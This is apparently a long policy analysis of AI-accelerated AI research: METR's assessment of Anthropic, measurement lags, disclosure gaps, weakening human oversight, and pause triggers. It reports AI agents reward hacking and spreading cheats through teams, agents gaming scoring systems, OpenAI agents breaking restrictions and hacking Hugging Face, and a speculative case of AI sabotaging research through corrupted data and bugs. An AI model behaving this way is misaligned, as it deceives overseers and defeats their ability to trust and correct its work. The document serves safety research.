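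Algorithmic efficiency, roughly what the feedback model calls software quality, is an earlier signal than benchmark scores because researchers can measure a gain on small training runs before a full-size model uses it. The gain still comes after the automation that produced it. Some improvements found on small runs don't carry over to large ones, and companies guard these numbers because rivals could learn from them.

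Staff surveys can detect a change almost as soon as it happens, but people judge their own speed badly. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

In October 2026 Anthropic's employees voted with emoji reactions on how much their best internal model helped, and the average answer was that it made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A twelvefold gain for individuals is at least compatible with a doubled pace for the company, as Cotra (2026) worked out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning runs as follows:

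1. AI progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software progress has to run two to three times as fast for the total to double.
2. Software progress itself needs both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of research labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as effective.
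3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the necessary gain might be about tenfold.

The second step depends on an assumption that Cotra chose for simplicity, so the close match with the polls may be luck. The twelvefold figure also does not mean that Anthropic has passed the elevenfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues calculated a self-sustaining loop would require. Their figure is for Claude Opus 4.8, and a more capable model would have to bring a larger gain to meet the same condition.

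The volume of code also rises early, but it overstates the speed-up. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Suppose that coding is half of a researcher's job, that AI does nothing for the other half, and that output is the geometric mean of the two. Eight times as much code then means √8, or about 2.8, times the research output. If we take the square root again, as Cotra does to allow for experiments, software progress is about 1.7 times as fast. If AI-written code also takes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job, the final figure drops to about 1.45. Some of the extra code may also be worth little, since engineers now write small tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

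### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had far better data than the public does. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

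The access had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked nor was invited to try the models themselves. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it splits compute between safety and capabilities.

METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, for its main measurement. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

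The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to count. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores might be too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. It remains unclear whether the other companies have accelerated, because METR had this kind of access only at Anthropic.

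METR gave its overall estimate of a doubled pace only for well-specified tasks, and how far it applies to open-ended work is much less certain. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and its team was not unanimous. The estimate rested partly on unpublished evidence, so the benchmark analysis is only part of the case for it.

The cause of a speed-up matters as much as its size, since only a speed-up that comes from AI feeds back into AI self-improvement. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. This was a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set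 up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, then AI alone has made progress about 2^0.8, or 1.7, times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project use that figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimate that a 1.7-fold pace puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*, their group's scenario in which AI research automation leads quickly to superintelligence. They have made a large revision to their forecasts based on one assessment of one company. All of them now expect that in 2027 a company will probably be able to do without its human researchers, whereas in August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds of that happening before 2029.

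Outsiders can't properly check METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because, according to its opening notice, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help rival developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate which of them depended on redacted material.

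According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public therefore got mainly benchmark scores, which lag, and little of the evidence that might show what comes next. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That may be the most important finding for deciding whether to restrict AI research automation, and it is among the hardest to verify.

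Sam McCandlish, who co-founded Anthropic and oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. If he is right, publishing a detailed warning could make the acceleration worse. The redacted evidence probably wouldn't settle the question either way, though. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

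### From the July models to a public warning

Anthropic's safety policy includes a warning level for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra summarises its two conditions: progress is running, or Anthropic expects it to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI research automation is a plausible cause.

These conditions don't quite match what METR measured. METR compared the current pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which it suspected might have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If Anthropic had once sustained a higher rate, twice METR's baseline would fall short of the warning level. Cotra nevertheless concluded from the published assessment that Anthropic had already crossed that level.

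In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of employees who used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to questions like these. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative.

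METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also pointed out that the report depended heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published, such as its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Two of METR's other comments look prescient. It wrote that Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it, and it asked the company to report more leading indicators.

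In April Anthropic said its acceleration was well short of a doubling. Its next risk report came out on 14 August and covered February to July. By then Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold.

The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company's strongest task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

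Anthropic sounded less sure in the private version of the report, which METR read. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a multiple of 1.97 from one leading indicator in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. A reader of the public report would have thought the company was safely below its warning level, when its own estimate put it roughly at that level.

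METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning level. Cotra reports that in the same week, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that it might meet the threshold imminently.

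The period from 15 July to 5 November was 113 days, or about 16 weeks. METR started work at Anthropic after four weeks, worked there for eleven, and published a week later. The period is about 13 months if counted from October 2025, when the benchmark trend steepened, but nobody could have established a new trend in its first weeks.

### Time horizons and tests that run out

The other main evidence on the pace comes from time horizons, which METR measures on its own test tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

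The measurement gets harder as models improve. To find out how long a task takes a skilled person, evaluators ideally pay several people to do it. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold in a year, from 27 hours to 270, or nearly seven working weeks. One human attempt at such a task would take almost half as long as the delay in the Anthropic case. Evaluators can estimate the human time instead, but that makes the results less reliable.

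By March 2026, METR's older task set had nearly run out of tasks hard enough to measure the strongest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that it put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months takes about 13 months to grow that much, so the measurement could hardly have placed the model to within a year of progress.

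The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for the uncertainty in how long people take on each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

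At the current growth rate, a 2.3-fold error would make a limit set at a fixed horizon take effect about four months too early or too late. A trigger tied to the doubling time would avoid most of that error, but evaluators would have to wait for enough models to see the doubling time change. The doubling time could also be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

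The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while longer tasks get steadily harder with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Rapid growth within the shorter range could be mistaken for an acceleration in AI progress.

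Most of these tasks also have answers that a computer can check. METR's November update added some that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks resemble choosing a research direction, which is the part of AI research that sceptics expect people to keep doing longest. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but evaluators can't yet measure that progress as precisely as progress in coding.

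Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in actual research. He compared projections from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The projected length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's. The length in OpenAI's data also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

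These ratios depend on how he converted Epoch index scores into time horizons, so the conversion may account for part of the gap. His comparison of growth rates is the more serious challenge, because a benchmark that exaggerates ability by a constant factor still shows the right pace. If the benchmark increasingly exaggerates ability at real work, it would show an acceleration where there is little or none, and a trigger based on it would stop useful research unnecessarily.

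### What companies have to disclose

Data from real research would help settle this, but companies hold nearly all of it. In January 2026, Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper examined how frontier AI rules in the United States and the European Union apply to systems that companies use only internally. Those rules mainly concern systems released to outside users, and it is sometimes unclear whether they cover unreleased models. Where they do apply, they tend to require an assessment at a particular moment, but companies keep changing their internal systems. Regulators also depend on companies to tell them which internal systems exist.

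Those gaps most affect the case that matters most for recursive self-improvement, which is a model that speeds up research at its own developer and that nobody outside can buy.

Regular reports would help only if they were frequent. If they came every three months, a change just after one report would stay undisclosed for about 13 weeks, which is not much shorter than the 16-week delay in the Anthropic case. Useful reports would include the share of research spending that goes to compute rather than staff, and how researchers divide their time. Both could change before benchmark scores do. A company that feared helping its rivals could give the sensitive numbers only to auditors or government officials.

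Without such rules, measurement depends on a company's willingness to cooperate. Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, and METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its access to companies. A developer that wanted to hide an acceleration would not give outside evaluators access.

### Whether 16 weeks is too long

The Anthropic case is evidence against the claim that a dangerous acceleration would arrive without warning. The company was tracking its own pace, and by August its private estimate of the speed-up was close to two. Outside evaluators largely confirmed that estimate while people still directed the research. METR also thought the July models posed little catastrophic risk, so the warning level may have worked as intended, with the models crossing it well before the danger.

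Supporters of early restriction can answer that one company's partial automation was an easy case. The measurement delay M and the response time R must still add up to less than D, the time from the first sign to the point of no return. In the worked example with λ − β at 0.39, D is 7.6 months. If M is 16 weeks, or 3.7 months, a little under four months remain to decide on a limit and put it into force. With λ − β at 0.1, D is 27 months and a 16-week delay hardly matters.

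That example starts from full automation, which Anthropic hasn't reached, so a warning at today's stage might leave more time than the example implies. But new models can already come out faster than evaluators can assess them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that rate, at least one successor would come out before evaluators finished a 16-week assessment.

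The length of M also depends on who needs convincing. Anthropic had an estimate close to two within a month of the July models. METR needed until the autumn, and the public had to wait until November. A legislator who won't act on redacted evidence is still waiting. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment, which would give lawmakers the evidence without giving it to the company's competitors.

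Evaluators could also be quicker next time. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to its internal risk teams'. Evaluators who already knew the data could avoid the four-week wait and probably much of the eleven weeks of work. They would still have to wait for enough new models to distinguish a lasting change in the trend from a single jump, and only more frequent releases would shorten that wait.

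## How human oversight weakens as AI does more of the research

A warning about runaway progress helps only if people can still find and correct problems in the research. The argument's third premise is that they become less able to do this as AI takes over more of the work. This would bring the point of no return closer even if AI progress got no faster.

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, and it shows more clearly how much work has moved to AI than how many mistakes people now miss.

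### The share of work that AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding agent. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because it can't trace all of Claude's code and because ordinary software tools produced some of the remainder.

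The share of research that Claude leads is more informative than the share of code it writes, because an engineer can control a project without typing any of the code. Chan and colleagues report that Claude's share of research leadership rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic measured this by sampling about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and internal messages. Claude investigated how staff had done each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but Claude did none of it entirely alone. People therefore depend on Claude to measure how much of the research it leads, and a bias in its ratings would affect the result.

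Anthropic says that complete recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, and that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals. To test research judgment, it had a Claude model that could see how each session ended compare the AI's suggested next step with the researcher's. The model rated the AI's suggestion higher 64% of the time at 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, but only about 20% of the time at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. People still have something to contribute when research changes direction.

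### Output outgrows review

Anthropic's code output has risen eightfold. The company warns that this overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers have to read every line, useful or not. An engineer who used to spend one hour a day reading colleagues' code would now need eight hours to read it with the same care.

Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. This is partly good, because it keeps research from moving faster than people can review it. Oversight weakens when a company removes the bottleneck by reading less carefully, checking only a sample or handing the review to AI. Competition gives companies a reason to do this, and Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause only if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

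People already see very little of what Anthropic's agents do. In August, an automated system checked more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000. A second system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a person. If each transcript takes half an hour to read, reading all 100,000 would take 50,000 hours a week, or the work of 1,250 full-time staff.

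Reading only 50 of the flagged transcripts could be sensible, since most may be harmless, but only if the software puts the most serious cases at the top. People who read only those 50 would not find out if it had ranked a dangerous case lower.

### People lose practice

Reviewers also need to be able to recognize faults, a skill researchers learn largely by running experiments and working out the causes of strange results. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunity to notice problems and the expertise to fix them.

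Some of Anthropic's staff describe doing less of the work themselves and sometimes losing track of it. One had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". In a separate study of its workforce, Anthropic found that some people welcomed thinking at a higher level, while others worked less with colleagues as they worked more with AI. These anecdotes don't establish that anyone has become a worse reviewer.

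Anthropic's staff have corrected Claude or taken over its tasks less and less often for a year. By May Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to a Claude model that judged the sessions. Claude has probably improved a great deal, but people would also make fewer corrections if they had become worse at spotting mistakes. A company could separate the two explanations by planting known faults in AI-written work and counting how many its reviewers catch.

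People have given up detailed knowledge before without losing control. Most programmers never read the machine code their programs are translated into, yet modern programming languages let them build more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intended. But that translation follows fixed rules that engineers can test thoroughly, whereas an AI agent chooses how to carry out an instruction and may choose differently next time. The comparison is reassuring only if agents become similarly dependable.

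### AI systems review other AI systems

The obvious way to review more work is to use AI reviewers. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they merge. The company tested the reviewer on past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website. Existing checks had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third is a real improvement.

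That result supports adding an AI reviewer to human review. It is much weaker evidence for replacing human reviewers, because the test left out the bugs that people had caught, some of which the AI reviewer might have missed. The bugs were also presumably accidental, while a reviewer of advanced AI systems might have to find faults that another system had deliberately hidden.

A second reviewer adds most when its mistakes differ from the first's. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of faults get past both. If they have the same blind spots, 10% do, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Copies of one model, or models with similar training, are likely to share some blind spots.

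In an August 2026 study of automated safety research, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of AI agents at work. It found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. The researchers were cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating, because the agents' written reasoning still tended to reveal it. They warned that future models' reasoning might not. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and note that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

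### Cheating spreads through teams of agents

The OpenAI agents that broke the company's restrictions in July 2026 also hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Controlled experiments can show how often agents lead each other to misbehave, which a single incident can't.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, each experiment with its design and predictions fixed in advance. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had the wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or tailor code to them, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to produce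 the faulty answer.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. In the first round, while the record was still empty, 33% cheated. The main cause was a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents with an empty record didn't get the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

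Once the record contained a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A company that tested these agents one at a time would badly underestimate how often they cheat in a team.

Catching cheats did not stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Nearly all the cheats were labeled "rejected" in the record, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated. One likely reason is that even a rejected cheat showed agents how to pass a test that honest code couldn't pass.

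Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment with smaller teams, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

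Automated research teams would use shared code, shared results and automatic scores. If one agent found a way to make a training method look better than it is, the score would improve, and other agents could copy the trick before any person looked at it. Anthropic researchers have found that teams of AI agents can produce solutions that are more effective than those of single agents but less aligned with people's intentions.

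Vaid's experiments don't show how often cheating spreads between AI agents in real research. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, used only programming problems with one faulty test, and ran about 80% of the agents on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So the spread is not inevitable, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

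The habit was also fairly easy to break. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem cheated.

### Flaws pass into successors

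In those experiments, the cheating spread through shared records and conversations, which people could delete. The models did not change. A flaw is harder to remove once a new model has learned it in training.

AI systems that do AI research can affect their successors through the training data they write, the training methods they choose and the tests they build. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of later ones. This can happen without anyone intending it. If an agent selects training examples with a faulty score, the next model learns from whatever the score favoured. Several studies cited by Vaid found that models that learned reward hacking in training later misbehaved in unrelated tasks. It is still unclear whether an accepted cheat that gets into training data causes lasting misalignment.

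Anthropic worries that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent but less understood until people lose control. A simple calculation shows how that might depend on oversight. Suppose each flaw that people miss leads to m flaws in the next generation, and people catch a share c of them before they can affect anything further. The number of flaws then changes by a factor of

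m(1 − c)

in each generation. With m at 1.5, people who catch half the flaws bring the factor down to 0.75, and after five generations only about a quarter of the original number remain. If they catch only a fifth, the factor is 1.2, and there are about two and a half times as many flaws after five generations. A modest loss of oversight can therefore turn a shrinking problem into a growing one.

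Nobody has measured m or c for AI research. If AI systems mostly fix their predecessors' flaws, m could be well below 1, and the flaws would die out even with little human review. The calculation also treats all flaws as equally serious, although a single flaw in the system that checks all the others could matter more than thousands of ordinary ones.

### Larger jumps leave fewer failures to learn from

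Developers learn a lot from the failures of systems that are not yet very dangerous. When a model cheats and hides it clumsily, researchers can study the behaviour and improve their monitoring. If the next model is much more capable, it may hide its cheating well, and researchers will never have seen the intermediate stages.

A new model can already be much more capable than the one before it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis on a forecasting blog, compares Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, with Mythos Preview, from April. It estimates from a chart that Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher on a capability index, a gain that had previously taken around six months.

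Faster research would make such jumps routine unless developers also produced models more often. If a new model takes three months to train and the pace of progress doubles, each model brings six months of progress at the old rate. If the pace increases tenfold, each model brings two and a half years of progress.

Developers can fill some of the gap by testing checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training. This should reveal common failures, but rare ones usually appear only when many people use a system for a long time. A failure that happens once in a million tasks has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests.

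### AI can also speed up safety research

The best reason to doubt the premise is that AI can also speed up AI safety work. If monitoring and alignment methods improve as quickly as the systems they apply to, people might keep control even as they do less of the research.

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave an open safety problem to a team of Claude agents. The problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, which is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

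PGR = (result − weak model's score) ÷ (best possible score − weak model's score)

The best possible score here is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the weak model scored 60% and the best possible score were 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean a score of 64.6% and a PGR of 0.97 would mean a score of 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The agents chose their own experiments, but people had picked the problem, built the scoring system and suggested a starting direction for each agent. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked.

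The methods did not always work in new settings. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another failed on coding. When the researchers adapted one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect the problem was how they had drawn out the model's preferences, and that a better approach might have worked.

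The agents also found ways to cheat. Some picked the luckiest of many random runs, and others extracted correct answers from the scoring system. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found new ones. People caught the cheating, but in a small, closed problem with a known right answer.

Later results were more encouraging. In the August study that Opus 4.8 monitored, Anthropic had Claude work on ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. Claude closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. Its methods did better than those of 28 human safety researchers, though each person had at most eight hours and couldn't revise a proposal after seeing how it performed.

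Anthropic then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its safety training. In 60 hours Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version. So the failure to transfer in April was not a general limit, and a weaker AI system can do useful safety work on a stronger one. Anthropic cautions that the tests covered only known, fairly narrow failures, and that it did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

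These studies are good evidence against the claim that safety research must fall behind, but they also suggest where it might. In both studies, the agents had a score to improve, and Wen and colleagues expect designing good tests to become the main constraint on safety research. An automated researcher can reduce deception on a benchmark very quickly, but somebody first has to recognise a new kind of deception and find a way to measure it. If the supply of good tests still depends on people, it may not grow as fast as AI capabilities.

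People must also be able to understand the solutions. Wen and colleagues needed far less time to check the agents' ideas than they would have needed to invent them, and human oversight of automated research depends on that difference. They expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and they suggest training agents to keep their work legible. This training might slow the research, so competing companies would have some reason to skip it.

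### Whether AI systems would decline to improve themselves

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives a different reason for optimism in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that a capable AI system would have the same reason as people to fear a more capable successor. He uses words such as "fear" as metaphors for how a system with goals would act.

Suppose an AI system whose goal is to make paper clips could build a better version of itself. The new version might have a different goal, compete for the same steel and shut down the original. Trying to give the new version the same goal would not reliably prevent this, because AI systems often learn something slightly different from what their training rewards. In one experiment Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys, and it learned to collect keys even when it had more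 than it could use. To build a safe successor, an AI system would therefore have to solve the alignment problem, just as people do.

Salib then argues that AI systems would probably understand the danger of improving themselves before they were able to do it. Recognising the danger seems easiest, since most people can understand it, while only a few people can improve AI and nobody has solved alignment. He concludes that AI systems would hold off until they could improve themselves safely, so progress would level off at around human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say".

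AI systems may have very little say in whether an AI company builds their successors. Anthropic's managers decide whether to build the next Claude, and Claude does research because people assign it. A system doesn't need to want a successor to run the experiments that lead to one. Salib accepts that people could push AI to superhuman levels themselves, including by running millions of human-level systems and letting them coordinate. He also excludes from his argument AI tools that have no understanding of their own goals, and calls their use to improve AI a serious danger. His argument therefore gives a reason to think AI systems are less likely to start improving themselves unprompted, but it hardly applies to improvement that a company directs.

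To stop a company's research, AI systems would have to refuse the work or sabotage it. If they refused openly, the company could retrain them or use another model. Salib suggests that they might instead corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code and produce false results that lead to dead ends. Such sabotage could slow the feedback loop only if people could no longer notice what their AI systems were doing.

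## Whether limits triggered by evidence could act in time

The main alternative to early restriction is a limit that people agree on now but that takes effect only when a trigger is met, such as a doubling in the pace of progress. It would not restrict useful research until there was evidence of danger. Its success depends largely on the response time R, which is the time between the warning and a binding limit. OpenAI can stop a model's output in under a minute, but Congress has not yet passed any law that would let it slow the whole industry.

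### A pause at twofold speed

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, worked out a detailed trigger in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), which he called a rough research note. He thinks it could be extremely dangerous for AI to make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020 to 2023. A company that used to halve the compute it needed for a given capability once a year would then halve it every four months, an eightfold gain in a year. Davidson compares this to getting from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year without extra compute. But the starting point would be a system that could already automate more than three-quarters of AI research tasks, and progress might soon speed up further.

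He would therefore have companies pause at a twofold speed-up unless they already had strong protections. These include security that could keep a government from stealing the model, monitoring that could stop a misaligned system from corrupting its successors, and an outside body that signs off on any decision to speed up. He would also have each company set its own speed limit, with an exception if keeping to it would put the company behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception is understandable, but every company in a close race could try to claim it.

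A short burst of progress might be luck, so Davidson would wait until three years' worth of progress at the old pace had happened within 18 months, and would have companies check every two months. If AI were very likely causing the speedup, one year's worth in six months would be enough.

Averaging progress over a long window filters out luck, but the average lags when the pace keeps rising. Suppose progress ran at its old pace until full automation and then followed the feedback model, in which the pace becomes infinite T months after full automation. If T were 19, the current pace would be almost six times the old one by the time the 18-month average had doubled. When the six-month average had doubled, the current pace would be 2.8 times the old one, just short of Davidson's danger level. If T were 67, the current pace would be 2.6 times the old one with the long window and 2.2 times with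 the short one. Davidson did not make this calculation, but it suggests that his 18-month test suits only a slow feedback loop.

He foresaw that a sudden acceleration would leave little time between a twofold and a threefold speed-up, so he proposed a second trigger based on what AI systems can do. A company might choose ten AI research tasks and pause if a new model could complete five of them without help. The test would only need to be easy enough that no system capable of tripling the pace could plausibly fail it, so it would not have to predict the size of the speed-up. If the company believed the result was a false alarm, it could let a few employees use the model, measure how much faster they worked, and then decide whether to continue.

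Tests of ability would trigger limits earlier than measurements of pace would, and possibly much too early. Anthropic's models had largely outgrown its strongest task-based tests by August 2026, when its published estimate of the speed-up was still less than twofold.

By Davidson's standards, Anthropic may already have reached the point where a company should pause. Cotra's reasoning implies that software progress has to run two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Davidson sets his warning level at twice as fast and his danger level at three times, although he measures from an earlier baseline than METR does. Yet METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low. Davidson's standards may be too cautious, or the danger may come from the systems that such models help to build next.

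### Thresholds based on how companies organise research

A trigger could also depend on how a company uses AI in its research. Krystal Jackson directs research on AI security at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

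For example, a rule might apply once an AI system could start training its own successor without a person's approval. An inspector could check this from a company's permissions and logs, without waiting to see a trend across several new models. The measurement delay M might then be days instead of months.

Permissions on paper may not reflect who makes the decisions. A company could keep a person in the approval chain who accepts everything the AI proposes, and a rule based on permissions would miss this. The same rule would restrict a careful company that gave its systems a lot of freedom in a small, isolated experiment that posed little danger. To avoid both errors, an inspector would also need to look at how much compute the system controlled and how often people rejected its proposals.

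The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes broad agreement that self-improving AI systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus yet on its form. The institute is writing guidance with developers and researchers, and wants to do so before people begin to lose meaningful control.

### Anthropic's trigger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a threshold for automated research that the company could meet before measuring any speed-up. One way to meet it is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is the AI-driven doubling of pace that METR looked for, which Anthropic may either "observe or expect".

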